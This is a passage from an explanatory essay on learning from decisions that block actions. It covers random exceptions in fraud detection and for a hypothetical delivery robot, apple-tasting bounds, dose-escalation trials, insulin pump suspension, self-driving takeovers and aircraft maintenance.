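The conclusion changes if the judges release only 50 of the 100 defendants, 5 of whom reoffend. Between 5 and 55 of the 100 would then have reoffended if released. At 55, the figure most favourable to the algorithm, detention is wrong for 45 defendants and release for 55, so the test can't reject the algorithm. Analysts often also assume that outcomes are **missing at random**, which here means that the detained defendants would have reoffended at the same rate as the released ones. The estimate is then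 10 out of 100, and release looks far better. But if the judges learned something in interviews that the records leave out, the detained defendants may have been much more dangerous, and the true figure could be as high as 55.

These comparisons also count an unnecessary detention and a new crime as equally bad. If a new crime counts 20 times as much, as in the robot's ratio, the result of the first example reverses. The 6 known reoffences alone would count as 120, while detaining all 100 defendants would count as at most 94.

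Neither the test nor the missing-at-random estimate works for a group with no observed outcomes. Judges who overrule an algorithm provide outcomes for cases it would have blocked, but the delivery robot never overrides its own switch. For an aisle it has always avoided, the records alone are compatible with any collision risk from 0% to 100%.

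## What do deliberate exceptions reveal, and what do they cost?

The delivery robot can narrow that range only by sometimes driving down an aisle that its rule blocks. A **deliberate exception** is a blocked action that the designers allow, usually at random and in limited numbers, to see what happens. Unlike Wei's changing threshold, this method keeps the cutoff fixed and lets through a small share of the cases above it.

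### Letting one case stand for twenty

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payment company Stripe uses exceptions to study fraud. Its model gave each card payment a risk score and blocked those above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model by the same method on the same amount of data, but the new model did much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model's blocks, which had changed the data used to train the second.

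The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would block. Manapat illustrates it with invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the cutoff for blocking. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 had a 1 in 20 chance of getting through, so each counts 20 times, which gives an estimate of 80,000 frauds and 20,000 good payments among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the model would block 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and one in five of the payments it would block is good. The company also counts each of the 5,000 payments 20 times when it trains the next model.

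### Why the choice should be random

Suppose the robot's rule blocks 2,000 trips down an aisle. Half fall in quiet hours, when the true collision risk is 1%, and half in busy hours, when it is 9%. If staff pick the exceptions themselves, they will probably pick quiet hours, see about one collision in 100 trips and conclude that the aisle is safe. Choosing exceptions at random would show the true average of 5%.

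The chance of an exception can vary between cases, as long as the designers know it and it is above zero. If the robot makes an exception for 10% of the quiet trips and 2% of the busy ones, it will make 100 quiet trips, with an average of 1 collision, and 20 busy trips, with an average of 1.8. The raw collision rate is 2.3%, which is too low because quiet trips are overrepresented. Counting each quiet trip 10 times and each busy trip 50 times gives 100 collisions in 2,000 trips, or 5%.

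Manapat recommends varying the chance in this way. The model's predictions are least certain just above the cutoff, so Stripe lets more of those payments through and lets almost none through at the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. But rare exceptions get very large weights. If Stripe lets through one payment in 10,000, a single fraud among them counts as 10,000 frauds, so one case can greatly change the estimate. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) also warns about dividing by small probabilities.

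A robot's designers should also set a second, higher limit above which they allow no exceptions. If a group of blocked trips really has a 40% collision risk, 250 exceptions would cause about 100 collisions, only to confirm that the block was right. But with this limit, no trip above it gets tested. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that a rule learned from data gathered under a fixed cutoff can be worse than the best one available. A policy that gives every case some chance of acceptance can learn the best rule, but this guarantee doesn't extend to cases that are never accepted.

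If the limit on exceptions depends only on estimated risk, it also prevents the agent from correcting its worst overestimates. It seems better to base the limit partly on how severe the harm could be, which designers can often judge without relying on the estimate being tested. For instance, they might rule out exceptions beside a staircase, whatever the estimated risk.

### How many exceptions a test needs

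The numbers here are a worked illustration for the robot, not a published result. Suppose a group of blocked trips has a true risk of 2% and the cutoff is 5%. The designers want an 80% chance of showing that the risk is below the cutoff (the test's **power**). They also want at most a 5% chance of passing a group whose risk is really 5%. If every blocked trip has the same chance of becoming an exception, the usual formula for the number of exceptions is

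[1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 252.

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% error rate and the 80% power. At a true risk of 2%, about 250 exceptions cause about five collisions.

The number rises steeply as the true risk gets closer to the cutoff:

| True risk of the blocked group | Exceptions needed | Average collisions |
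|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 1 |
| 2% | 250 | 5 |
| 3% | 630 | 19 |
| 4% | 2,700 | 110 |

Exceptions can therefore expose a large overestimate fairly easily, but correcting a small one may not be worth it. The process is also slow. If the robot makes an exception for one blocked trip in 20, it needs 5,000 blocked trips to make 250 exceptions. A fleet would reach that number faster, but its result would be an average across aisles, and a group of aisles with an average risk of 2% can include one with a risk of 10%.

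Exceptions in a wrongly blocked group are a net gain by the designers' own standard, which counts each collision as 20 short trips. If 250 trips cause five collisions, the designers gain 250 and lose 100. If the true risk is 8%, the same 250 trips cause about 20 collisions, and the designers gain 250 but lose 400.

This is why the test needs a stopping rule. Because collisions come in whole numbers, an exact version of the test uses 234 exceptions and passes the group if there are six collisions or fewer. The robot can therefore stop at the seventh collision, when the group has already failed, as in the earlier 50-trip trial. If the true risk is 8%, stopping then reduces the average number of collisions from 19 to 7, after about 88 trips, without changing the error rates.

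A sequential test can stop even sooner. After each trip, the designers compare how likely the record so far would be at a risk of 2% and at a risk of 5%. They reopen the aisle if the record is 16 times as likely at 2%, which takes 90 trips if there are no collisions. They end the test if the record is at least 4.75 times as likely at 5%, which happens after two collisions in the first 10 trips, three in the first 41 or four in the first 71. The error rates are roughly the same as before, and the test causes between three and four collisions on average whether the true risk is 2% or 8%.

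### What apple tasting adds

A fixed test is used to answer one question about one group, while the apple-tasting model covers a longer run of decisions. In this model, a learner finds out whether an apple is good only if it eats it, and it has to keep its total mistakes low. Eating a rotten apple and throwing away a good one each count as one mistake.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, showed how to convert an ordinary learning method, which hears the truth after every decision, into one that works under this restriction. Suppose the ordinary method wrongly accepts at most *M*₊ apples and wrongly rejects at most *M*₋. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result for *T* apples: the converted method makes at most

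*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes on average.

The square root reflects a tradeoff that any designer of exceptions faces, between eating rotten apples and throwing away good ones. Suppose the learner overrides each rejection with probability ε. On average, it then eats at most ε*T* rotten apples, and it throws away about 1/ε good apples before an exception reveals each of its *M*₋ errors. The sum ε*T* + *M*₋/ε is smallest when ε is √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋). With 10,000 apples and four possible errors, the best override rate is 2%, and the learner makes at most about 400 of these mistakes. With a million apples, the best rate is 0.2% and the total is 4,000, so 100 times as many decisions lead to only 10 times as many mistakes.

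If eating a rotten apple were 20 times as bad as wasting a good one, the same balance would give an override rate of about 0.45% for 10,000 apples, instead of 2%. More serious harm therefore means fewer exceptions and slower correction.

Raman and colleagues prove that when the kind of apple settles whether it is good, only three growth rates are possible as *T* increases. The number of mistakes can stay below a constant, grow with the square root of *T* or grow in proportion to *T*. Simple cases show how they arise:

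- **Constant:** exactly one kind is rotten. The shopper eats everything until the first rotten apple and makes one mistake.
- **Square root:** at most one kind is good. If 10,000 apples come in 100 kinds of 100 each, tasting one of each kind means eating about 100 rotten apples, and tasting none may mean throwing away 100 good ones.
- **Proportional:** apples above some unknown size are good, and an adversary chooses which one comes next. The adversary can keep presenting sizes in the range that the shopper is still unsure about.

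Outcomes in the robot's aisle are partly random, so a version with noisy labels fits the aisle better. For that version, Raman and colleagues find that regret grows roughly with the square root of *T* whenever the task is learnable.

These methods made exceptions at random, and until recently it was unclear whether a learner without randomness could succeed in general. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved that, in the noise-free setting, any task a randomised learner can learn is also learnable without randomness. Their bound is larger by a factor of √(log *T*), which is about 3.7 for a million apples. A simple timetable may still be unsafe, because a robot that makes an exception every seventh day might test the aisle only on Sundays, when nobody is there.

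In both versions the learner can't control the order in which the apples arrive. Devale and colleagues let the learner choose it. If apples above an unknown size are good, the shopper can start with the largest and work down to the first rotten one, making a single mistake where an adversary could have forced thousands. Choosing the order doesn't help with the 100 kinds of apple, because the learner can't infer anything about one kind from another. Devale and colleagues prove that without noise, the number of mistakes on *n* apples follows one of four rates: constant, growing but no faster than the logarithm of *n*, roughly the square root of *n*, or proportional to *n*. With noisy labels, only the last two are possible.

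For a robot fleet, this suggests testing blocked cases in order of estimated risk, starting with those just above the cutoff, if there is good reason to think that true risk rises with the estimate. Otherwise, the order may not matter much.

### Investigating only the most suspicious claims

Insurers learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it, and they typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, compared this strategy with a randomised one, in which a claim's chance of being picked is proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. If three claims have predicted probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the usual strategy always picks the first, while the randomised one picks the third a tenth of the time.

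In the simulation, each claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, and the insurer had to learn how much weight each one carried. Both true weights were 1. Each strategy was run 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run. The usual strategy always picked a claim with both characteristics at 1. The chance of fraud in such a claim depends only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit the results as well as the true ones. But for a claim with the first characteristic at 0 and the second at 1, those weights would put the chance of fraud at 50%, when it is really 73%. The insurer's estimates settled on the true weights under the randomised strategy, but on wrong ones under the usual strategy.

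The usual strategy's problem was a lack of variety, not a biased sample. Revelas and colleagues prove that the insurer can update its model as if it had picked claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on past data. If the model has the right form, the insurer doesn't need the inverse weights that Stripe uses. But more data of the same kind still can't separate the two characteristics.

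Revelas and colleagues also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible fraud rate for each group of claims and investigates the group with the highest draw. It learned about high-fraud groups early but was worse at learning about low-fraud ones, which it seldom chose. The comparison somewhat favoured their strategy, because the simulated fraud followed the type of curve that strategy assumed. They only conjecture that their strategy always learns the truth, and they measured learning, not how much fraud each strategy caught.

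The insurer also risks much less than the robot when it makes exceptions. It explores by checking claims that seem honest, which takes staff time and may annoy customers. The robot has to enter aisles that seem dangerous, so picking exceptions in proportion to estimated risk would be a bad rule for it.

### A model that sees only confirming outcomes

A model can grow more confident in a mistake as it retrains. Valdrighi and colleagues construct a lending example in which every applicant would repay. A single feature *x* is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum *B*, and estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θ*x*)). The lender accepts an applicant if θ*x* is at least 0.

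With any θ above 0, the lender accepts only applicants with *x* = 1. They all repay, as the model predicts, and a larger θ fits these outcomes even better, so retraining on them pushes θ up to *B*. If *B* is 3, the model gives accepted applicants a 95% chance of repaying and rejected ones a 5% chance, although all of them would repay. The lender sees every loan repaid but turns away nine in ten good applicants. If it had seen every applicant's outcome, the best θ would have been 0. The model is too simple to predict that everyone repays, but with θ at 0 the lender accepts everyone.

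Random exceptions would correct the error, but only if the lender weights them correctly. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender accepts a random 5% of the 900 it would otherwise reject. It then has outcomes for 100 ordinary acceptances and 45 exceptions. If it counts all 145 equally, the best-fitting θ is about 0.8, and the new model still rejects everyone with *x* = −1. If it counts each exception 20 times, the 45 exceptions represent all 900 applicants, and the best-fitting θ is 0.

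Unlike the people in that example, real applicants react to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated lending with credit-score data, over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. Each new model changed the next round's scores, raising them for applicants more likely than not to repay and lowering them for the others. A lender that retrained only on accepted applicants ended up further from the model it would have trained with full information, and adding data from earlier rounds barely helped. A method that divides by the chance of acceptance failed altogether, probably because a fixed cutoff makes that chance zero for rejected applicants.

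Valdrighi and colleagues' own method came closest to the full-information model. Like Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, it assumes a limit on change, in this case on how much the probability of repayment can differ between similar applicants, and uses the worst case for anyone rejected. Accepting some applicants at random can help the lender estimate that limit. With 2,000 random acceptances and an assumed shape for the repayment curve, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the limit at 0.29, when the true value was 0.15. Even with this overestimate, the model's final loss rose by only 0.001.

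Valdrighi and colleagues leave continued random acceptance to future work, so their simulation doesn't show how well ongoing exceptions would do. It does suggest that exceptions go out of date. If people change in response to a model, data from last year's exceptions no longer describes current applicants, and the lender has to make new exceptions.

### Who bears the risk?

The objection to trial trips also applies to exceptions, because the people in the aisle bear a risk above the designers' own limit and gain nothing from it. Choosing exceptions at random spreads the risk more fairly than hand-picking them would, but those people still haven't consented, and someone who walks down the aisle every day may face dozens of exceptions.

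The reply is that false blocks also harm people, though less visibly. Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, points out that wrongly blocked payments cost merchants revenue. Kilbertus and colleagues note that an applicant refused a loan never gets a chance to repay it. If a lender's first policy rejects everyone from one demographic group, refusing on ethical grounds to make exceptions would keep that group excluded.

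The reply is strongest when the person at risk also stands to benefit. A borrower who gets a loan as an exception wanted the loan, and patients who join a trial of an automated insulin pump can weigh the risk for themselves. The reply is also fairly strong when the organisation running the test bears most of the loss. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through, and a company can decide to spend its own money that way.

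The case for exceptions is much weaker for the robot. Five collisions may be worth 250 short trips by the designers' ratio, but the people who get hit didn't set that ratio. Before making exceptions, the designers could consult the people who use the aisle, limit the number of exceptions per aisle, and have someone walk beside the robot with a stop button. If a collision could cause serious injury, saving a few minutes per delivery doesn't seem to justify running the test.

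Even a justified test should end once designers have the answer. They may still need a few exceptions to notice when conditions change, but any beyond those put people at risk without affecting any decision.

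## What have medicine, driving and aircraft maintenance learned from their own cutoffs?

Phase I trials of cancer drugs give a new drug to people for the first time, so doctors have to choose doses before they know how dangerous each one is. These trials enrol patients instead of healthy volunteers, partly because the drugs can be so harmful. *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* describes the usual aim as finding the **maximum tolerated dose**, the highest dose with acceptable toxicity. Doctors commonly assume that a higher dose works better against the tumour and causes more side effects. A dose that is too low therefore also harms the patient, because it leaves the cancer untreated.

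In the delivery robot's terms, the task action is a higher dose and the fallback action is a lower one. Statisticians define "acceptable" as the share of patients who would have a severe reaction at the maximum tolerated dose, and they often set it at one in three. That is far above the robot's 5%, but many of these patients have few other options. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 early cancer trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to the treatment.

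The traditional method is the **3+3 design**. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher one. If one of the three has a severe reaction, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of them has a severe reaction. Escalation ends if two patients have severe reactions at the same dose.

If a dose's true rate of severe reactions is 15%, less than half the target, there is still a 19% chance that escalation ends there and no patient gets a higher dose.

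### Escalation with overdose control

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed **escalation with overdose control**, a method that uses all the results so far and directly limits the chance of an overdose. After each patient, a statistical model estimates the probability that the maximum tolerated dose lies below any given dose. The next patient gets the dose for which this probability equals a set limit, often 25%. For example, if the model gives a 25% chance that the maximum tolerated dose is below 200 mg, the next patient gets 200 mg.

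The target of one in three is the share of patients who would react badly at the right dose, and the 25% limit is the highest chance of exceeding that dose that doctors will accept. Together they make an upper-bound rule, which blocks any dose with more than a 25% chance of having a true risk above one in three.

The limit also implies a weighting of two errors, much like the one behind the robot's cutoff. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, explain that a limit of α treats an overdose as (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. An overdose counts as three times as bad at a limit of 25%, nine times as bad at 10%, and equally bad at 50%.

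The first patient gets the lowest dose, and a severe reaction at that point suspends or ends the trial. A trial of fluorouracil, given with two other drugs, used Babb and colleagues' method with possible doses from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface. If the maximum tolerated dose seems equally likely at first to be anywhere in that range, a 25% limit sets the second patient's dose a quarter of the way up, at about 211 mg. Wheeler and colleagues note that some clinicians may find such a jump too large so early in a trial. A 10% limit would give about 169 mg.

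An older method has no such margin. *Continual reassessment method* (1990) argued for giving each patient the dose that currently looks closest to the target. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* says that overdose control exposes fewer patients to possible overdoses than the older method does. It cites a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib that used the 25% limit.

### How one early reaction slows a trial

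A small invented trial shows a downside that the extra caution can have. The doctors are testing five doses and at first consider each equally likely to be the maximum tolerated dose. They assume that 33% of patients have a severe reaction at that dose. With each level below it, the figure falls to 20%, 10%, 5% and then 2.5%, and with each level above it, the figure rises to 50% and then 65%. Each patient gets the highest dose that has at most a 25% chance of being above the maximum tolerated dose. The true maximum tolerated dose is dose 4, but the doctors don't know this.

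The first patient gets dose 1 and has no severe reaction. The second gets dose 2 and has a severe reaction, which happens to only one patient in ten at that dose. The chance that dose 2 is too high rises from 16% to 36%, so the trial goes back to dose 1. The table shows what happens if every later patient does well.

| Patients | Dose | Chance afterwards that the next dose up is too high |
|---|---|---|
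| 3 and 4 | 1 | 24.8% |
| 5 to 8 | 2 | 22% |
| 9 to 12 | 3 | 23% |
| 13 | 4 | |

Patient 6 would have been the first to get dose 4 if the early reaction hadn't happened, but after that reaction, a 12-patient trial ends before anyone gets that dose. This assumes that patients 3 to 12 all avoid a severe reaction, which has only about a 24% chance of happening. If one of them has a reaction, the trial takes even longer to reach dose 4.

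If the limit had been 50% from the third patient onwards, patient 8 could have had dose 4. More patients would then have received doses that might have been too high.

Unlike the robot's detour, a lower dose provides evidence about the blocked action. Each patient who does well on dose 1 makes it less likely that dose 2 is too high, so with enough patients the trial can correct its overestimate of dose 2's risk. The strength of this evidence depends on what the doctors assume about higher doses, and in this example their assumptions are exactly right.

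### Raising the limit during the trial

Many designers start with a strict limit and raise it to 50% as results come in, at which point patients get the dose in the middle of the model's range for the maximum tolerated dose. This helps because researchers often use that middle value as their final estimate, and under a fixed limit it can be much higher than any dose a patient in the trial received.

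But Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, points out that when the limit rises on a timetable, the model may recommend a higher dose straight after a patient has had a severe reaction. This happens when the rise in the limit raises the dose by more than the reaction lowers it. Statisticians call this **incoherent** escalation. In a similar case, from a real trial that used continual reassessment, both patients given 25 mg had severe reactions, and the model recommended 40 mg for the next ones.

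Wheeler and colleagues proposed raising the limit only when a patient does well. For a trial of 40 patients with a target of one in three and a starting limit of 25%, their rule is

limit = 25% + 25 points × (patients without a severe reaction, leaving out the first) / 12.7,

up to a maximum of 50%. Each patient who does well adds about two points, so the limit reaches 50% after 13 of them. A patient who reacts badly leaves it where it was, and the model then never recommends a higher dose for the next patient.

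They compared this rule with a fixed 25% limit and several other rising limits, simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients for each of ten drugs with different toxicity. With six fixed dose levels, the 25% limit led to slightly fewer severe reactions and to fewer overdoses than the rising limits. But for the eight drugs whose maximum tolerated dose was above the lowest level, it gave that dose to the smallest share of patients. For the other two drugs, the lowest dose was the correct one, and the fixed limit gave it to the largest share of patients (66% and 40%).

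The final recommendations followed the same pattern. Wheeler and colleagues scored each method's accuracy on a scale where 1 means it always picks the right dose. The rising limits scored at least 0.9 for five of the ten drugs, while the fixed limit did so for three. Researchers tended to end up below the true maximum tolerated dose when they recommended whichever dose the fixed limit would have allowed next, and above it when they used the middle of the model's range instead.

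So strict limits do seem to hold trials at doses that are too low, though the evidence comes from simulated drugs, not the record of real trials. Wheeler and colleagues' rule, which waited for good results before raising the limit, performed about as well as rules that raised it on a timetable. Incoherent recommendations were rare in the simulations. They raised the dose by only 1 to 11 mg when doses were continuous, but by 50 mg when dose levels were fixed.

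Most of the simulated drugs followed the type of curve the model assumed. In two more tests with other curves and six dose levels, the fixed limit was the worst at recommending the right dose, though it still gave the fewest overdoses.

Few trials used the method in its first years. One review that Wheeler and colleagues cite found it in only 3 of 1,235 phase I cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006, and another found 17 trials that used it between 2001 and 2013. The 3+3 design remained popular, although it raises doses slowly and leaves much of the trial's data unused.

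### Treating patients or learning the dose

Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010) proved in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-Finding Studies* that a trial which always gives the best-looking dose can't be relied on to settle on the right one. Their result covers every design that gives only one dose from some point on. Without very strong assumptions about how toxicity rises with dose, no such design has a **consistent** estimate of the maximum tolerated dose, meaning one whose chance of being wrong shrinks to zero as the number of patients grows.

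Suppose a trial is looking for a dose that causes severe reactions in 33% of patients. It settles on one, and results from thousands of patients show that the rate at that dose is exactly 20%. The next dose up would be a better choice if its rate were 35%, but not if it were 60%. Too few patients received the higher dose early on to tell which is true, and no more will receive it.

Doctors don't know precisely how risk rises with dose. If they did, they could work out the risk of the next dose up even from a trial stuck at one dose. In the invented trial with five doses, for example, a 20% risk at one level would mean a 33% risk at the next.

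Bad luck can send a trial to the wrong dose and keep it there. For example, a trial might seek a dose that causes severe reactions in one in three patients, and test two doses, the lower with a true risk of 15% and the higher exactly on target at 33%. Three patients get each dose, and each later patient gets the dose whose observed rate is closer to one in three, or the lower dose if there is a tie. There is a 26% chance that at least two of the first three patients on the higher dose have severe reactions, an observed rate of 67% or more. The lower dose then almost always looks closer to the target, and still does as its observed rate settles near 15%, so the higher dose gets no more patients.

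A trial can avoid this by continuing to test just two doses. In *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011), the same researchers explain that, under certain natural assumptions, a trial can find the right dose if it eventually concentrates on two neighbouring ones and works out which has a risk closer to the target. The split can be unequal. For example, the trial could deliberately give the less promising dose to 10 of the first 100 patients and 100 of the first 10,000, so that the share of patients on it shrinks but the evidence about it keeps growing.

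A phase I trial is too short for that kind of guarantee to help much. If one dose has a risk of 20% and the other 35%, and patients are split equally between them, a trial needs about 150 patients to have a 95% chance of identifying the second as closer to one in three. With 40 patients, the chance is about 80%.

The theorem still matters for how doctors interpret a small trial. If almost all the patients received one dose, doctors can learn a good deal about the safety of that dose but little about whether the next higher dose would have been better. Later trials usually use the dose recommended in phase I, so a mistake can affect many more patients than the few dozen in the original trial.

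### Insulin pumps that stop before glucose falls

People with type 1 diabetes often wear a pump that supplies insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin overnight can cause seizures and, rarely, death. Some pumps therefore stop when a program predicts that glucose is about to fall too low. If glucose then stays normal, the record from that night doesn't show whether the pump needed to stop.

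In *A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia*, Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues (2014) tested such a system by leaving it off on a random half of the nights. They followed 45 people aged 15 to 45, most of them for 42 nights. A bedside laptop read a glucose sensor and, on active nights, suspended the insulin pump if it predicted a glucose level below 80 mg/dL within half an hour. Participants didn't know which nights were active. An alarm sounded at 60 mg/dL every night, so they had some protection even when the system was off.

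Glucose fell to 60 mg/dL or lower on 21% of active nights and 33% of the others. The relative difference was larger for long episodes. Glucose stayed that low for more than two hours on 3% of active nights and 11% of the others.

The trial also shows roughly how often the pump stopped insulin unnecessarily. It suspended insulin at least once on 76% of active nights. On nights with the system off, glucose fell to 70 mg/dL or lower on 45% of nights. Nights were assigned at random, so without a suspension, glucose would also have fallen that low on about 45% of active nights. So on at least 31% of active nights, or about four in ten of those with a suspension, the pump stopped insulin when glucose would have stayed above 70 mg/dL without the suspension.

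Not all of these were errors by the program's own standard, since it was designed to keep glucose above 80 mg/dL. They also did little harm. Morning glucose was above 180 mg/dL after 27% of active nights and 21% of the others, but levels above 250 mg/dL were equally common after both, and there was no increase in ketones, the acids that build up when the body has too little insulin. The designers had limited the possible harm by restricting suspension to two hours in any two and a half hours and to three hours per night.

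The downside was somewhat greater in children. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, reports that 11- to 14-year-olds had morning glucose above 180 mg/dL after 42% of active nights and 32% of other nights. Again, ketones didn't increase significantly.

Randomly assigning nights lets researchers work out how many suspensions were unnecessary, but not which ones. The trial left out nights of illness and people with poorly controlled diabetes. The sensor that triggered the suspensions also measured the results, which Maahs and colleagues say could slightly exaggerate the benefit.

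Randomly leaving the system off was easier to justify than the robot's exceptions, because a night without the system was just an ordinary night with a standard pump, plus an alarm.

### Takeovers in automated cars

When a company tests an automated car on public roads, a trained driver often sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks wrong. The company then can't observe what the software would have done next. It can't leave the driver out at random to find out, because the car might hit pedestrians, so developers simulate what would have happened without the takeover.

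The car records what its sensors detect and what the software was planning. Engineers simulate the scene from just before the driver took over, but leave the software in control. They check whether the simulated car hits anything and, if so, how fast.

Suppose software is driving a car at 10 metres per second when someone steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The human driver takes over and brakes immediately, and at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the car stops in 10 metres. If the software would have braked one second later than the driver did, the car would have travelled another 10 metres and stopped after 20, so the takeover wasn't necessary. If the software would have braked two seconds later, the car would have reached the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

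That last result assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking. A real pedestrian might have seen the car and jumped back, or frozen in front of it. Engineers can rerun the car's actual software, but they have to model how everyone else behaves, and whether the simulation ends in a crash can depend on how quickly the modelled people react.

These simulated events can outnumber the real ones. In 2020 the driverless-car company Waymo reported 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with a trained driver on board. Eighteen of these actually happened, and the other 29 occurred only in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

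Developers can check a simulator against events in which nobody intervened, because they know how those ended. But drivers take over when a situation looks dangerous, so the events available for checking are mostly the milder ones. A simulator that predicts these well may still be wrong about the dangerous ones.

Simulation spares bystanders the risk of a real test. Once a company removes the driver, bystanders lose some protection, and engineers see real outcomes instead of simulated ones. An automatic emergency brake can still hide what the rest of the software would have done, but engineers can also simulate what would have happened without the brake.

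### Aircraft parts that never get to fail

If an airline replaces a part every 1,000 flying hours and 300 parts have reached that limit without a failure, the risk of a part failing sooner is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. But the airline can't tell from these records whether the parts would have lasted 1,100 hours or 10,000.

Maintenance engineers call the underlying problem the **Resnikoff conundrum**. An accurate analysis of failures needs data on many failures, but maintenance of a critical part is meant to prevent them, so better maintenance leaves less data for improving it. The conundrum is named after Howard Resnikoff, who wrote the mathematical companion to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report by two United Airlines managers for the US Department of Defense.

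Nowlan and Heap's answer was **age exploration**. An aircraft enters service with short intervals between inspections, and the airline lengthens them as it learns how the parts age. This is a strict-first schedule with a planned way to gather evidence. The early caution costs fairly little because new fleets start small. United's Boeing 727s flew 34,300 hours in their first year and more than 400,000 a year once the fleet reached full size.

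Much of the evidence comes from undamaged parts of engines that failed for some unrelated reason. Mechanics inspect these parts when the engine arrives at the workshop, and Nowlan and Heap call them **opportunity samples**. The samples are close to random as long as the failure had nothing to do with the part being inspected, and no aircraft has to fly with an older part just to provide them.

Certain parts of an engine on the Douglas DC-10 could at first run for only 1,500 hours without an inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration required inspections of two sets of parts before that limit could rise. Either both sets had to have run for between 1,000 and 1,500 hours, or one had to be in that range and the other had to have run for at least 500 hours.

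An inspection shows how worn a part is or how far a crack has grown, so the airline can often see a failure coming long before it happens. If inspections showed only whether a part had failed, two clean ones would be very weak evidence, because they would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault in up to 78% of parts. The airline also keeps inspecting after each extension, and the oldest parts provide the next warning.

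Airlines don't get opportunity samples of an aircraft's structure, because nobody takes a wing apart to repair something else. So they start by inspecting the aircraft with the most flying time. If those show no deterioration, the others can usually wait longer before their first inspection.

A case from the early 1960s shows how inspection can replace failures as a source of data. Two Pratt & Whitney JT4 engines failed critically within three months because of wear in their turbine blades. United began checking all engines of that type for loose blades. Mechanics removed many engines that would probably have failed later, and no more failed in service from that cause. After the manufacturer redesigned the blades, the number of loose ones fell to zero, and United stopped the checks about three years after the first failures. United could tell that the checks were no longer needed because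 they showed how often blades came loose, even while they prevented failures.

Sometimes no inspection can warn of a failure. Nowlan and Heap describe a compressor disk that was failing on fairly new engines with no visible sign beforehand. The stress on the disk was greatest when the pilot first applied takeoff power, so the airline had pilots hold the aircraft on the brakes at the end of the runway and apply full power there. Several disks broke, which was expensive, but this happened on the ground instead of in the air.

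Age exploration also showed that many of the old limits had little effect. Nowlan and Heap found that complex equipment, which can fail in many ways, loses little or no reliability with age unless one type of failure dominates. Replacing or overhauling such equipment at a fixed age therefore prevents few failures, if any, so airlines had been removing sound equipment for little or no benefit.

The problem remains when a dangerous failure gives no warning and nobody can cause it safely. If maintenance can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, Nowlan and Heap require engineers to redesign the part, for example by adding a backup.

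### What the fallback leaves visible

In all four fields, people can still learn something about an action after the cutoff blocks it. A lower dose still causes some side effects, the glucose sensor runs even when the pump is off, the car's cameras keep recording, and a mechanic can examine a part that comes off early.

| Field | Source of the missing data | Who bears the risk | What remains unknown |
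|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | Patients on lower doses, and a limit that rises with good results | The patients in the trial, partly for the benefit of later ones | Whether the next dose up would have been better |
| Insulin pumps | Random nights with the system off | The users, who also benefit | Which individual suspensions were necessary |
| Automated cars | Simulation of the seconds after a takeover | Nobody during the simulation, but other road users if it is wrong | How other people would have reacted |
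| Aircraft parts | Parts from engines that failed for other reasons, and the oldest aircraft | Passengers and crew, though inspection catches most wear early | Failures that give no warning |

Randomizing nights gives the most trustworthy answer because it needs no model of what would have happened. Maahs and colleagues could do this because a night without the system was ordinary care and low glucose is usually treatable. A cancer trial can't assign doses purely at random because some might kill patients, so it relies on assumptions about how toxicity rises with dose. Crash simulations rely on even more assumptions, but they are used because pedestrians never agreed to take part in a test.
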